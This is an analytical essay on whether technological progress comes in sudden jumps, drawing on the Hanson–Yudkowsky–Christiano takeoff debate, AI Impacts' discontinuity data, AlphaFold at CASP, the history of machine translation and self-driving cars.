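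AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that human knowledge can be unnecessary, at least in a game with exact rules where a program can create its own training data. It is weaker evidence that one laboratory can stay ahead. Facebook built its own version within two years, although Yudkowsky had suggested that others lacked the Google chips or DeepMind expertise to copy it immediately. Wu then outperformed Facebook's version with a fraction of the computation. DeepMind had also relied on outsiders for residual networks, an important component.

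Hanson replied that one large event should do little to change anyone's estimate of how often large events happen. People who already expect occasional big earthquakes learn little from seeing one. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

Hanson also proposed a test that does not depend on famous examples. If progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the field's citations. In most academic disciplines, the distribution of citations has nearly the same shape once each paper's count is divided by the average for its discipline and year. He expected machine learning to fit this pattern.

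Hanson noted a weakness in the test. Citations may depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance. Suppose the best advance in one field is ten times as large as the next best, while in another field it is only slightly larger. If researchers cite the best paper most in both fields, the two will look the same in the citation data. Hanson thought this unlikely but suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant.

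One reader replied to Hanson with the example of the atomic bomb. It required many small improvements, none of which produced any explosive power on its own, but together they produced an explosion equal to 22,000 tons of TNT. Research can therefore consist of small steps, as Hanson says, and still suddenly change what a machine can do.

### Jumps in 38 technological trends

Grace and colleagues looked beyond AI for evidence. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015; last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ships, bridges, explosives and chess programs. They started with cases that seemed likely to contain jumps, found historical data, and calculated how fast each measure had been improving.

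For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. If it now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five and is 95 years ahead of the trend. Grace and colleagues recorded every jump of at least ten years. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new figure to count as a real departure.

Ten events clearly put at least one measure more than 100 years ahead of its previous trend. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. On average, the large and clear jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in a trend. The figure for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to jump. These results fit Hanson's view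 that most progress comes in small steps, although large jumps are still too common to rule out.

The kind of measure made a big difference.

| Kind of measure | Example | Trends | Jumps of ten years or more | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | Size of a ship | 16 | 73 | 4.6 |
| Technical feature | Brightness of a light source | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Performance of a product | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0.3 |
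| Other | Books produced in a century | 8 | 5 | 0.6 |

Jumps were much more common in a product's secondary features than in measures of how well it does its job. This is what Christiano's theory predicts, because people work hardest on what buyers want. The steamship *Great Eastern*, for instance, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in size, but it never had enough customers and ran at a loss. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy per unit of weight, but not clearly ahead in energy per dollar.

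The table is not strong proof, because it includes only six trends in product performance and some of the jumps depend on which curve one draws through the earlier data. Royal Navy warships account for 17 of the 73 jumps in product features, and all 17 disappear if one assumes ship size was following a steeper, accelerating curve.

Neither AI trend in the study contained a jump of ten years. In image recognition, AlexNet, the network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in 2012, though only two years of earlier contest results were available for comparison. The ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 were also fairly smooth. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts their largest jump at a little over five years, around 2007. Part of that jump may come from how the ratings were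 measured, since the Swedish rating list moved to faster computers in 2008.

By the same standard, AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol would not have counted as a jump, and AlphaGo Zero would have been a borderline case. But ten years is a long time in a fast-moving field. Go programs took about thirty years to get from beginner level to superhuman play, whereas the tallest human structures grew by only eight metres in the 7,000 years before the pyramids.

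AI Impacts also warns against drawing conclusions from jumps in measures that nobody had tried to improve. For example, the number of scooters of a particular brand rises from zero to one on the first day of production, an infinite but uninteresting percentage increase. AlphaZero's ability to learn several games with one system may also have been a jump, but AI Impacts would first want to know whether anybody had previously worked on that ability.

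Christiano used the same reasoning against one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples, the large difference in achievement between chimpanzees and humans. Evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability, so a small change could bring a large gain. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales rise overnight once it does. The essay also criticises both men for repeatedly choosing historical comparisons that suited them. A better test would be a problem that many people had worked on, with a measure of success agreed before the jump.

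### AlphaFold: a test in a busier field

Protein-structure prediction comes close to that description. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so biologists had long wanted to calculate it from the sequence of amino acids.

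Since 1994 researchers have held a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) every two years. The organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The teams predict the shapes, and independent judges compare the predictions with the real shapes.

The usual score runs from 0 to 100. Judges lay the predicted shape over the real one and find the percentage of amino acids within one, two, four and eight ångströms of the correct position (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The score is the average of the four percentages. When a prediction scores above 90, the remaining differences are about as large as the errors expected in the experiments, according to IUCr's *DeepMind and CASP14*.

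DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018, with AlphaFold. *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, a widely read post by the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, reported that it had finished comfortably ahead of the second-placed team in free modelling, the category for proteins with unfamiliar shapes. *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, by the blogger automatic-ally (2018), compared the scores with those from earlier rounds. The best score had risen from about 40 in 2016 to about 58, 1.8 times the average improvement. The second-placed team had improved by about the average amount.

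These figures imply a normal gain of ten points per contest, or five a year. AlphaFold's extra eight points put it about 1.6 years ahead of the trend. KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind's Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* (2019) estimated that, even at AlphaFold's faster pace, reliable scores of around 85 were about four years away.

In 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on about two-thirds of all targets, and DeepMind reported a median of 87 in free modelling, 47 points above the best score of 2016. At the old trend of five points a year, that gain would have taken more than nine years. It took four, so AlphaFold 2 was about five years ahead of the trend, a lead similar to AlphaGo's when it beat Lee Sedol.

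The estimate is rough because the proteins differ from one contest to the next and the trend comes from only a few rounds. The size of DeepMind's lead also depends on how it is measured. *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* describes AlphaFold 2 as five times better than its closest competitor. On moderately difficult targets, however, the best other teams typically scored 75 out of 100 and AlphaFold 2 about 90, so the other teams fell short of a perfect score by about 2.5 times as much.

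#### What DeepMind added

DeepMind based the first AlphaFold on an existing approach. When two amino acids touch in a folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other, because the second change makes up for the damage from the first. By comparing related proteins from many species, a program can find positions that change together and infer that they are close. Academic groups were already using deep networks for this before 2018. In *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, Senior, Evans and colleagues describe how the first AlphaFold used a network to predict the distances between pairs of amino acids, then used those distances to guide the search for the protein's shape.

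AlphaFold 2 changed much more of the design. As *AlphaFold 2 is here* explains, the program finds similar sequences, and a specially designed network extracts information from them. A second network turns that information directly into the position of every atom. The program then repeats the process with its answer as an input, so it can correct mistakes.

Both versions of AlphaFold depended on data and methods that other people had paid for. The AlphaFold 2 paper, which HackerNoon's *AI can now predict protein shapes with near perfect accuracy* reproduces, credits the steady growth of the public Protein Data Bank, the explosion in genetic sequencing and the rapid development of deep learning. Even a rich laboratory could not have built AlphaFold 2 in 1995, because most of the data did not exist.

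By 2018, though, everyone in the field had access to the same data. AlQuraishi counted dozens of academic groups, with researchers probably in the low hundreds. He put DeepMind's team at about ten, and the paper on the first AlphaFold has 19 authors. He contrasted this with Go, which only a handful of people had worked on and which had no direct applications.

The calculation that worked for AlphaGo does not work for AlphaFold. Suppose 200 academics each spent half their time on protein structure prediction, for a total of 100 person-years of work annually. Nineteen people at DeepMind working full time for two years would have added 38 person-years, less than five months of the field's normal effort. But the first AlphaFold was about 19 months ahead of the trend, and AlphaFold 2 was about five years ahead.

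Organisation may explain part of the difference. If there were 40 academic groups, they averaged five people each, and they competed with one another for publications. DeepMind could put a larger team on one program and share everything within it. AlQuraishi called the result an indictment of academic science, and blamed its structure more than a shortage of talent or money. In the formula, the academic field had plenty of E but a low λ, because the groups duplicated so much work.

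Computing power was probably a smaller advantage. DeepMind said training AlphaFold 2 took the equivalent of 100 to 200 GPUs running for a few weeks. At $2 per GPU-hour, running 150 GPUs for three weeks would cost about $150,000. Failed experiments would have added a lot to that, but a well-funded university group could have afforded the final run.

#### Why the drug companies didn't do it first

AlQuraishi was even harsher about the pharmaceutical industry. He complained that companies like Novartis, Merck and Pfizer, with their hundreds of thousands of employees, had let an outsider beat them on a problem that mattered far more to them than to Google's parent company, Alphabet. He thought their research groups focused too narrowly on particular drug targets.

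If he is right, protein folding is a good example of the market failure that Yudkowsky described, and it counts against the third step of Christiano's argument. In 2021 Christiano guessed that AlphaFold 2 had fairly little value, but said he did not know what it was good for or how many people had been working on the problem.

Both could be partly right, because scientific value is different from what a buyer will pay. A drug company that develops a general method of predicting protein shapes still has to find a drug, test it and get it approved. If somebody else publishes the method, the company can use it for free, so it has little reason to fund the work, however useful the result would be to biology. DeepMind had another source of demand, the prestige of solving a famous scientific problem, and two members of the team later shared a Nobel Prize for it. Christiano's theory is easier to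 defend if "valuable" means profitable for whoever does the research.

#### The second jump was larger than the first

After 2018 the whole field knew that deep learning could produce a large improvement. In 2020 about half the teams mentioned deep learning in their summaries, and Microsoft and Tencent took part. Christiano's theory predicts that this new interest would make another big lead less likely, but DeepMind's lead over the trend grew from under two years to about five.

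In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi judged that the first AlphaFold was within the range of what academics might have achieved, but that AlphaFold2 was far beyond that range. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, he had not expected such results until much later. AlphaFold2 is the best evidence for Yudkowsky's view in either the AlphaGo or the AlphaFold case, since rivals had two years' warning, a public measure of progress and most of the same inputs, and still lacked the design that worked. But two years is a short time to hire people and start a new project, so heavier investment might have closed the gap by 2022 or 2024.

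AlphaFold 2 also comes close to meeting Hanson's condition of two large advances in a row. But people remember these two cases because they were surprising, and both came from DeepMind. They may be better evidence about what an unusually well-organised laboratory can do than about AI research in general.

Other groups caught up quickly. About a year after the 2018 contest, trRosetta, a program from academics, outperformed the first AlphaFold on the same kind of target. In July 2021, less than eight months after DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, David Baker's group at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which came close to its accuracy. Baker's group worked largely from DeepMind's short public description, because the full paper and code came out only that month. In 2022 OpenFold, a project that AlQuraishi helped lead, trained an open copy that matched AlphaFold 2.

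The speed of this imitation suggests that academics already had enough people and computers to do the work, but mainly lacked the right design and the confidence that it would succeed. A larger budget could have paid for more attempts to find that design, but nobody could have known in advance how many it would take.

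## Machine translation, 1954 to today: early demand and late success

The US government began funding machine translation in the 1950s, about half a century before computers translated well enough for everyday use. Officials worried about how little they knew of Soviet activities, and a machine that could translate Russian papers had an obvious use. A lack of sponsors therefore cannot explain the early failures, although a committee later questioned whether anyone had needed the translations.

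### The 1954 demonstration

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. Hutchins (2004) describes the program in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*. Its dictionary held 250 word stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents. Six rules chose between the equivalents and put the words in order. For example, the Russian stem "ugl-" can mean "coal" or "angle", so the program checked the ending that followed and printed "angle" if it was "-a" and "coal" if it was "-ya".

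The rules depended only on neighbouring items, and the sentences included no questions or negatives. Most of the 60 or so sentences followed a few patterns from organic chemistry, such as "They obtain iron out of ore". About 20 covered other subjects, and the developers had written dictionary entries to fit those particular sentences.

Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that machines might translate texts in important fields, in several languages, within five years, perhaps three. According to Chemical & Engineering News (1954), he estimated that scientific literature in general might need as many as 100 rules. Dostert also wanted the demonstration to attract research money, which it did only in 1956, after Soviet researchers had taken up machine translation. Georgetown then assembled more than 20 researchers, who abandoned the 1954 method within months.

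### What ALPAC found

By 1964 the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation had supported machine translation research for about a decade, and they asked a panel of scientists, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), for advice. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put the total spending at $19.8 million, including $11.9 million from the Department of Defense. Georgetown had received about $1.7 million, nearly all of it from the CIA.

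Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, estimates that spending on machine translation was closer to $12–13 million, because the reported total included computer equipment and linguistics that had little to do with translation. Even the lower figure is more than twice the rough $5 million estimate for IBM's whole Deep Blue effort, before adjusting the 1960s dollars for inflation.

The results were poor. John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, asked 18 Harvard students who knew no Russian to rate translated sentences for clarity on a scale from 1 to 9. Three human translations averaged between 7.4 and 8.3, and three machine translations between 4.7 and 5.7. A score of 5 meant a reader could work out the general idea only after considerable study.

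The Air Force employed 43 people to run its translation machine and correct the output. An average document took 109 days, while the Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that used freelance translators, promised 50 pages in 15 days. ALPAC estimated what each method would cost an agency that needed 11 million words of Russian translated a year.

| Method | Quality, in ALPAC's judgement | Yearly cost |
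|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | Good | $440,000 |
| Commercial contract translators | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |
| Machine, with human editing | Fair | $400,000 |
| Machine, unedited | Unsatisfactory | $80,000 or more |

ALPAC wrote that the freelance service could do the Air Force's work for less than half the price. The figure in its table is 60 per cent, because the table allows for a Russian text needing about a third more words in English. However, the Air Force costs excluded overheads, so the true gap was wider than the table shows.

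Unedited machine translation was by far the cheapest method, and the committee worked out when it would save money overall:

saving per 1,000 Russian words = $21.60 − $7.63 − $0.80 × N

ALPAC compared the price of human translation with the cost of machine translation plus the value of readers' extra time. Each reader needed about five more minutes to get through the machine's English, which ALPAC valued at 80 cents. Machine translation saved $13.17 with one reader but lost money with 18 or more. One agency made 175 copies of about nine-tenths of its translations, so the committee concluded that unedited machine output would be a false economy. The calculation counted every copy as a reader, although the committee also worried about translations that nobody read.

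### The argument that nobody needed it

ALPAC also disputed the demand for translation, writing that "there is no emergency in the field of translation". About 500 translators had registered for work with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators. A freelance service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The country spent only about $22 million a year on translation. Many scientists could avoid the expense by learning to read Russian papers in their own field, which took 200 hours or less.

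After 45 information offices said that a shortage of translators had limited their work, ALPAC asked them again. Nine clearly repeated the complaint, and seven of those blamed a lack of authorised posts, which was a budget problem. This is good evidence that the government could hire enough translators at 1965 prices.

The ALPAC report is weaker evidence about what people would want if translation became much cheaper. One government programme supplied free translations, and requests were five times what it could handle. ALPAC dismissed this demand, arguing that people always want more of anything free. That was a reasonable argument against hiring more translators, but a weaker one against developing a technology that could eventually make translation almost free. Hutchins adds that the committee considered only American government and scientific needs, mainly for Russian, and ignored those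 of commerce and industry.

ALPAC's findings show that demand for translation depended on quality and price, and that the machines of the time translated too poorly to compete on price. They therefore do not make translation a case of weak demand.

### After the cut

According to Hutchins, the study ended substantial American funding for about 20 years. Some of the decline had come earlier, as Harvard's project closed in 1964 and Georgetown's funding stopped after 1963. Nelson (1967) found few American projects left and wrote in *Science* that "the bloom is now off the rose". The University of Texas continued its work until 1975, and research went on in Europe and Japan.

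ALPAC had, however, wanted the government to support basic research on computers and language. Its chairman suggested $2.5–3 million a year, more than the earlier programme's average annual cost.

The older methods also survived outside the grant system. Peter Toma, who had left the Georgetown project in 1962, built a program that led to SYSTRAN, a commercial system that was still a leading competitor in the 1990s. Hand-written rules could therefore still be improved, although the programs that eventually overtook them worked differently.

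### Learning from the Canadian parliament

The new method came from speech recognition. In *Twenty Years of Bitext*, Brown and Mercer (2013) recall that their group at IBM heard about the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which the law requires in both English and French, from a colleague, John Cocke, who had learned of them from a stranger on a plane. The group, none of whom spoke French, first used the English half to improve speech recognition, and began experimenting with translation while their manager was on his summer holiday.

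Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, treated every English sentence as a possible translation of every French one. Given a French sentence, their program searched for the English sentence with the highest value of

Pr(English) × Pr(French | English).

The first term is the probability that someone would write that English sentence. The second is the probability that a translator would translate it as the French one. Roughly, the second term favors the right words and the first favors a sensible order.

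To estimate the second term, the program has to work out which words correspond, a step called word alignment. In "John loves nobody" and "Jean n'aime personne", "John" goes with "Jean", "loves" with "aime", and "nobody" with both "n'" and "personne". The records don't label these matches, so the program infers them from many pairs of sentences.

Suppose the model has only two sentence pairs, "John sleeps" with "Jean dort" and "John loves Mary" with "Jean aime Marie". A simplified version that ignores word order starts by giving each of the four French words a 25 per cent chance of translating "John". It then divides each French word equally among the English words in the same pair. "John" receives half of "Jean" from the first pair and a third from the second, or 5/6 in total, along with half of "dort" and a third each of "aime" and "Marie". These shares add up to 2, so the probability of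 "Jean" rises to 5/12, or 42 per cent. Dividing the words again with the new probabilities raises it to 53 per cent. The probability rises because "Jean" appears with "John" in both pairs.

Real data could produce odd results. The program gave a 99 per cent probability to translating the English word "hear" as "bravo", because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French speakers shout "Bravo!"

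In a test with a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, Brown and colleagues trained the program on 117,000 sentence pairs and gave it 73 new French sentences. They judged 48 per cent of its translations reasonable, though only 5 per cent matched the official version exactly.

IBM paid for this work at first, but its head of computer science called translation a luxury. A three-year contract from DARPA, the US military's research agency, kept the project going. Language Industry Monitor's *IBM* (1992) reported no clear sign that the company planned a product. In 1993 Brown and Mercer left for an investment firm that offered them 50 per cent more pay. The statistical method came from a handful of people whose employer had little commercial interest in it, much as Monte Carlo tree search came from a few academics.

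Statistical translation was not immediately better than the older methods. Wilks (1993) judged that the purely statistical system had not equalled SYSTRAN, and it still had not surpassed SYSTRAN in a DARPA competition in the mid-1990s, according to lecture slides from the University of Arizona. In 1992 Mercer had predicted that the older methods would be on the scrapheap within five years, but statistical systems did not beat all the commercial ones in a government evaluation until 2003.

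### Did the cut delay success?

In 1949, the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested using statistics for translation. Researchers soon dropped the idea on theoretical grounds, but Brown and colleagues thought the real obstacles had been weak computers and a shortage of text that computers could read.

ALPAC's figures suggest that the government could have bought the text. Typing cost about $4 per 1,000 words, so putting 100 million words in each of two languages onto punched cards would have cost around $800,000. Human translations already existed on paper, and the freelance service alone published 273,000 pages of them in the 1964 fiscal year.

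Computing power was a harder limit. In the late 1980s, IBM's program took about ten minutes to translate a ten-word sentence. If computation per dollar doubled every two years, the same sentence would have taken two weeks on equally priced equipment in 1966. By 1980 it would have taken less than three hours, which is slow but tolerable for research. The general procedure IBM used to learn alignments also appeared only in the 1970s.

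The funding cut therefore probably did not delay statistical translation before the late 1970s, but it may have delayed it by up to ten years after that. The later delay assumes somebody would have used the money to revive Weaver's idea, which is doubtful. More funding might only have paid for more hand-written rules. In 1988 an anonymous reviewer of the IBM group's first paper still wrote that experts had "universally recognized" the statistical approach as mistaken by 1950.

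### Web text and neural networks

DARPA also paid for the next steps, and in 2001 it started the yearly evaluations described in the Linguistic Data Consortium's *NIST 2005 Open Machine Translation (OpenMT) Evaluation*. The 2005 evaluation tested translation from Arabic and Chinese. BLEU, a standard measure, scores a program's translation from 0 to 1 by comparing its word sequences with those in human translations. In the 2005 results published by NIST (2005), the US standards institute, Google scored 0.513 for Arabic, and the next two systems scored 0.466 and 0.465.

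Och (2006) explained in *Statistical machine translation live* that Google wanted to give its users access to information in other languages. The company already had the data centres. In *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, Franz and Brants (2006) describe expanding the text about a thousandfold, from a few billion words. No sponsor could have bought such a collection in 1966, because most of it came from the web, which did not yet exist. At the 2013 workshop where Brown and Mercer spoke, the linguist Philip Resnik said it was depressing to spend a year on an idea and then gain more by doubling the training text.

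Franz Och, who worked on Google's system, told Xconomy that machine translation, once forecast to take five years, "took 60 years" (*Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity*, 2011).

The web also changed the economics of translation, because a translated web page often has only one reader, and ALPAC had found that unedited machine output saved money in that case. Without machine translation, the page would usually go untranslated, since nobody would hire a translator for it. Much of the demand that ALPAC could not find appeared once machine translation became free and tolerably good.

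In 2016 Google replaced its statistical system with a neural network that processes a whole sentence and then generates the translation piece by piece. Its researchers reported that human judges found about 60 per cent fewer errors on simple sentences. BLEU scores improved less, rising on a standard English–French test from about 0.37 for the older method to about 0.41. A new network design called the transformer reached about 0.42 in 2017. Christiano's description of translation as a long slog fits the BLEU scores better than it fits the error counts.

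Google's researchers designed the transformer with translation as its main test, and it later became the basis of large language models. Developers have since spent far more on those models than anyone spent on translation alone, mostly to sell other services, and better translation has been a by-product. At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation, the field's main annual comparison, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best systems for most of the language pairs judged by people. The organisers chose harder texts that year because the older tests had become too easy for the leading systems.

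### Languages with little text

Thousands of languages have few speakers and hardly any translated text. Companies expect little revenue from translating them, and translation programs have little text to learn from, so the demand and difficulty explanations both predict poor translation. The two causes are easier to separate in languages with only one of these disadvantages.

Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada, has only about 40,000 speakers. But the legislature of Nunavut publishes its debates in Inuktitut and English, and researchers have extracted about 1.3 million sentence pairs from them. Microsoft added the language to its translation service in 2021, working with Nunavut's government. Oromo, which tens of millions of people speak in Ethiopia and Kenya, has had much less translated text. The supply of text therefore matters separately from the number of possible users.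 The comparison does not fully separate text supply from demand, because Nunavut's government was willing to pay for translation and many Oromo speakers have little money to spend.

A shortage of text can also result from a shortage of money. If translators charge 10 cents a word, translating a collection as large as the Canadian parliament's English records would cost $10 million. A company would pay that for a language with a large market, but not for Inuktitut. In 2022 Meta released a model for 200 languages after paying translators to produce small training sets for some of them. It reported BLEU scores 44 per cent higher on average than those of earlier systems. Meta had also improved its methods and collected more text from the web, so the gain does not show how much the paid translations alone would have helped.

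The clearest evidence comes from Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Other researchers later found that similar models learned mostly from the example sentences and little from the grammatical explanations.

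Kalamang translation improved without anyone paying more for it. The improvement came from a general model that companies had built for other customers and from a linguist's earlier fieldwork. For a language this small, the lack of these inputs explains the delay better than the lack of buyers does, although the model would not exist without buyers elsewhere.

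## Self-driving cars: large investment and repeated delay

Self-driving cars have had the opposite history to translation into Kalamang. Cars that drove themselves as safely as people do could replace every taxi driver, and companies spent tens of billions of dollars developing them before they brought in any revenue. The cars still arrived late, which makes them the hardest case for the view that demand determines when a milestone is reached.

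### The DARPA races

The US Congress wanted a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. DARPA, the military research agency, found only a few groups working on the problem, and their prototypes often moved very slowly. According to its *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), DARPA therefore offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours, with nobody on board and no remote control.

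No vehicle got further than 7.4 miles in DARPA's first race. One got stuck on a football-sized rock, another drove through a fence and could not get back, and a large truck kept reversing away from bushes. DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race 19 months later. DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006) records that Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours. The third contest, in 2007, took place on a closed air base, which MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007) described as a mock city. DARPA put 30 professional drivers on the same streets and penalised robots that broke California's traffic rules.

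| Year | Course | Applicants | Finalists | Finishers | First prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 106 | 15 | 0 | $1 million, unclaimed |
| 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 195 | 23 | 5, one of them over the time limit | $2 million |
| 2007 | 60 miles of town streets | 89 | 11 | 6 | $2 million |

The official distances give a rough measure of progress. In 2004, 13 vehicles started and all failed, after covering a combined 29 miles, or about 2.2 miles per failure. In 2005, 23 vehicles covered 1,112 miles and 18 failed, or 62 miles per failure. The distance per failure rose 28-fold in 19 months, although the courses differed. The 2004 route had more climbing and some sharp switchbacks near the start, while the 2005 route had more curves and generally narrower roads.

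DARPA's prize was won quickly, while the Ing Prize for Go expired after 15 years with its top award unclaimed. One reason is that the driving teams could use parts already on sale, whereas Go programmers had no such set of parts to assemble. Stanford's team of about 50 started with an ordinary Volkswagen and added laser range finders, satellite positioning and six computers. DARPA judged that every vehicle in the 2005 race was mechanically able to finish, and called the contest largely a software race.

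Publicity also made the prize worth more than its face value. More than 330 accredited journalists attended the 2004 event, and Stanford's supporters the next year included Volkswagen, Intel and Red Bull. The 43 semi-finalist teams of 2005 had over 1,000 members. If each member worked one day a week for a year, the teams did 200 person-years of work. At the $200,000 per researcher-year assumed earlier, that work was worth $40 million, or 20 times the prize.

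But the two prizes also set very different tasks. DARPA chose a course without traffic or pedestrians that it thought vehicles might soon complete, and gave the teams a list of points to steer through. That is closer to the 11-stone handicap game, which a Go program did win, than to an even game against a professional. Driving anywhere as safely as a person would have been equivalent to the even game.

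Neglect is a good explanation for the timing of the desert crossing itself. Few groups had worked on fast off-road driving before a modest prize attracted many more, and the milestone followed within two years.

### What the money bought

Google hired several people from the contest teams and in 2009 began its own project, which it later renamed Waymo. Other companies followed. Early in 2020, Efrati's *Money Pit* estimated that 30 companies had spent at least $16 billion on fully self-driving cars. Half came from Waymo, Uber and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM).

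Estimates of total investment since then vary widely. Landymore's *Godfather of Self-Driving Cars Says the Tech Is Going Nowhere* put it at about $100 billion by 2022. McKinsey's *The road ahead for mobility investment* gives $231 billion of disclosed investment in "autonomous" technology since 2010. That figure probably overstates spending on driverless cars, because the underlying data, described in McKinsey's *Looking under the hood*, include very large deals for chip companies such as Arm. But it may omit car makers' internal spending. A total of about $100 billion by the early 2020s is plausible, but no public accounts support a precise figure.

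Even the lowest estimate is far more than in the other cases. If only a quarter of the $16 billion paid for engineers, that bought 20,000 researcher-years, about 800 times what IBM had put into Deep Blue by early 1996.

Much of this money produced no service. Uber spent around $2.5 billion in five years on a car that could not go more than half a mile without a problem, according to a report by The Information quoted in Slashdot's *How Uber Wasted $2.5 Billion on Self-Driving Cars*. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. WBHM's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* reported that GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis (driverless taxis) in December 2024, after more than $10 billion of operating losses.

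The companies had expected to succeed much sooner. Gizmodo Australia was already listing missed dates, including Uber's and Volvo's, in 2020.

| Year of forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people will ride in self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened rides without an attendant to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| 2016 | Ford: a fleet car with no steering wheel in 2021 | Ford closed Argo AI in 2022 |
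| 2017 | GM: a robotaxi service in dense cities in 2019 | Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022 and closed the service after an accident in 2023 |
| 2018 | Uber: driverless rides by the end of the year | Uber gave up in 2020 without offering one |
| 2019 | Elon Musk of Tesla: a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, at first with an employee in each car |
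| Before 2020 | Volvo: a fully autonomous car by 2021 | Volvo did not deliver one |

Forecasts like these help a company raise money and hire engineers, so they are not reliable evidence of what anyone believed. But the companies were also spending heavily on the assumption that the forecasts were right. The early trend may have misled them. If miles per failure had kept growing 28-fold every 19 months after 2005, the figure would have reached 100 million by 2012.

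This is close to the test proposed earlier, which was to increase effort greatly and see whether the milestone follows. For years it did not. Some of the effort was certainly wasted, because 30 companies each wrote their own software and drove their own test miles without sharing either, which lowers λ. But Uber and Cruise each spent far more than any Go or chess team ever had, and neither program lasted.

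### Why the last one per cent takes so long

Many times a second, a driverless car works out where it is, identifies the objects around it, predicts how each will move and chooses a path. An error in an early step leads to errors in later ones. If the software misclassifies a police officer directing traffic as an ordinary pedestrian, it will probably predict the wrong movement and then choose the wrong path.

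Developers can fix such an error once they know about it, but they have to encounter the situation first. Suppose that ten kinds of awkward situation each occur once every 100 miles, another ten once every 1,000 miles, another ten once every 10,000 miles, and so on. A team that drives a few hundred miles will see nearly all of the most common group. After the team fixes those errors, its car will fail about once every 90 miles, mostly in situations from the next group. A few thousand more miles will expose those, and once they are fixed, the car will fail about once every 900 miles.

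Each tenfold improvement therefore takes ten times as much driving as the one before. A car that handles 99 per cent of miles fails once every 100 miles, and one that handles 99.99 per cent fails once every 10,000. The gain is less than one percentage point, but on these assumptions it takes almost all of the test driving. This corresponds to β = 1 in the idea production function, where β measures how fast progress slows as the easy ideas run out.

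Real roads may be worse than this, since rare situations probably come in more kinds than common ones. Engineers can replay a rare event thousands of times in a simulator with small changes, and a learning system may handle a new situation that resembles old ones. Neither works well for an event unlike any on record.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

A company that has built a safe car still has to show that it is safe. American roads see a little more than one death for every 100 million miles driven. Take the rate as exactly one, and suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If its true rate were the same as that of human drivers, the chance of such a clean record would be

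P(no deaths) = e^(−n / 100,000,000).

This chance falls to 5 per cent when n is about 300 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need almost 14 years to drive that far. If one person died, the fleet would have to drive much further.

Showing that a car is safer than a human driver takes more miles if it is only somewhat safer. Suppose its true death rate is 20 per cent lower. Over 7 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 70 deaths and the cars about 56. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have 56 or fewer about one time in 20, so showing the difference with the same confidence takes roughly 7 billion miles. Developers also change the software constantly, so a sceptic can object that miles driven by last year's version prove little about this year's.

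Less serious accidents are more frequent, so they provide evidence sooner. If human drivers cause one injury claim per million miles, they should cause about 25 claims in 25 million miles. If a self-driving fleet caused only two or three over that distance, the difference would be very unlikely to be luck. The same distance would provide almost no evidence about whether the fleet causes fewer deaths, because human drivers would cause only a quarter of one death on average.

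### Capability, proof and permission

Self-driving cars have at least three milestones that can be years apart: being able to do the task, being shown to do it safely, and being allowed on the roads and widely used. AlphaGo, by contrast, did not need a licence, and its five games against Lee Sedol were enough to convince most people of its ability.

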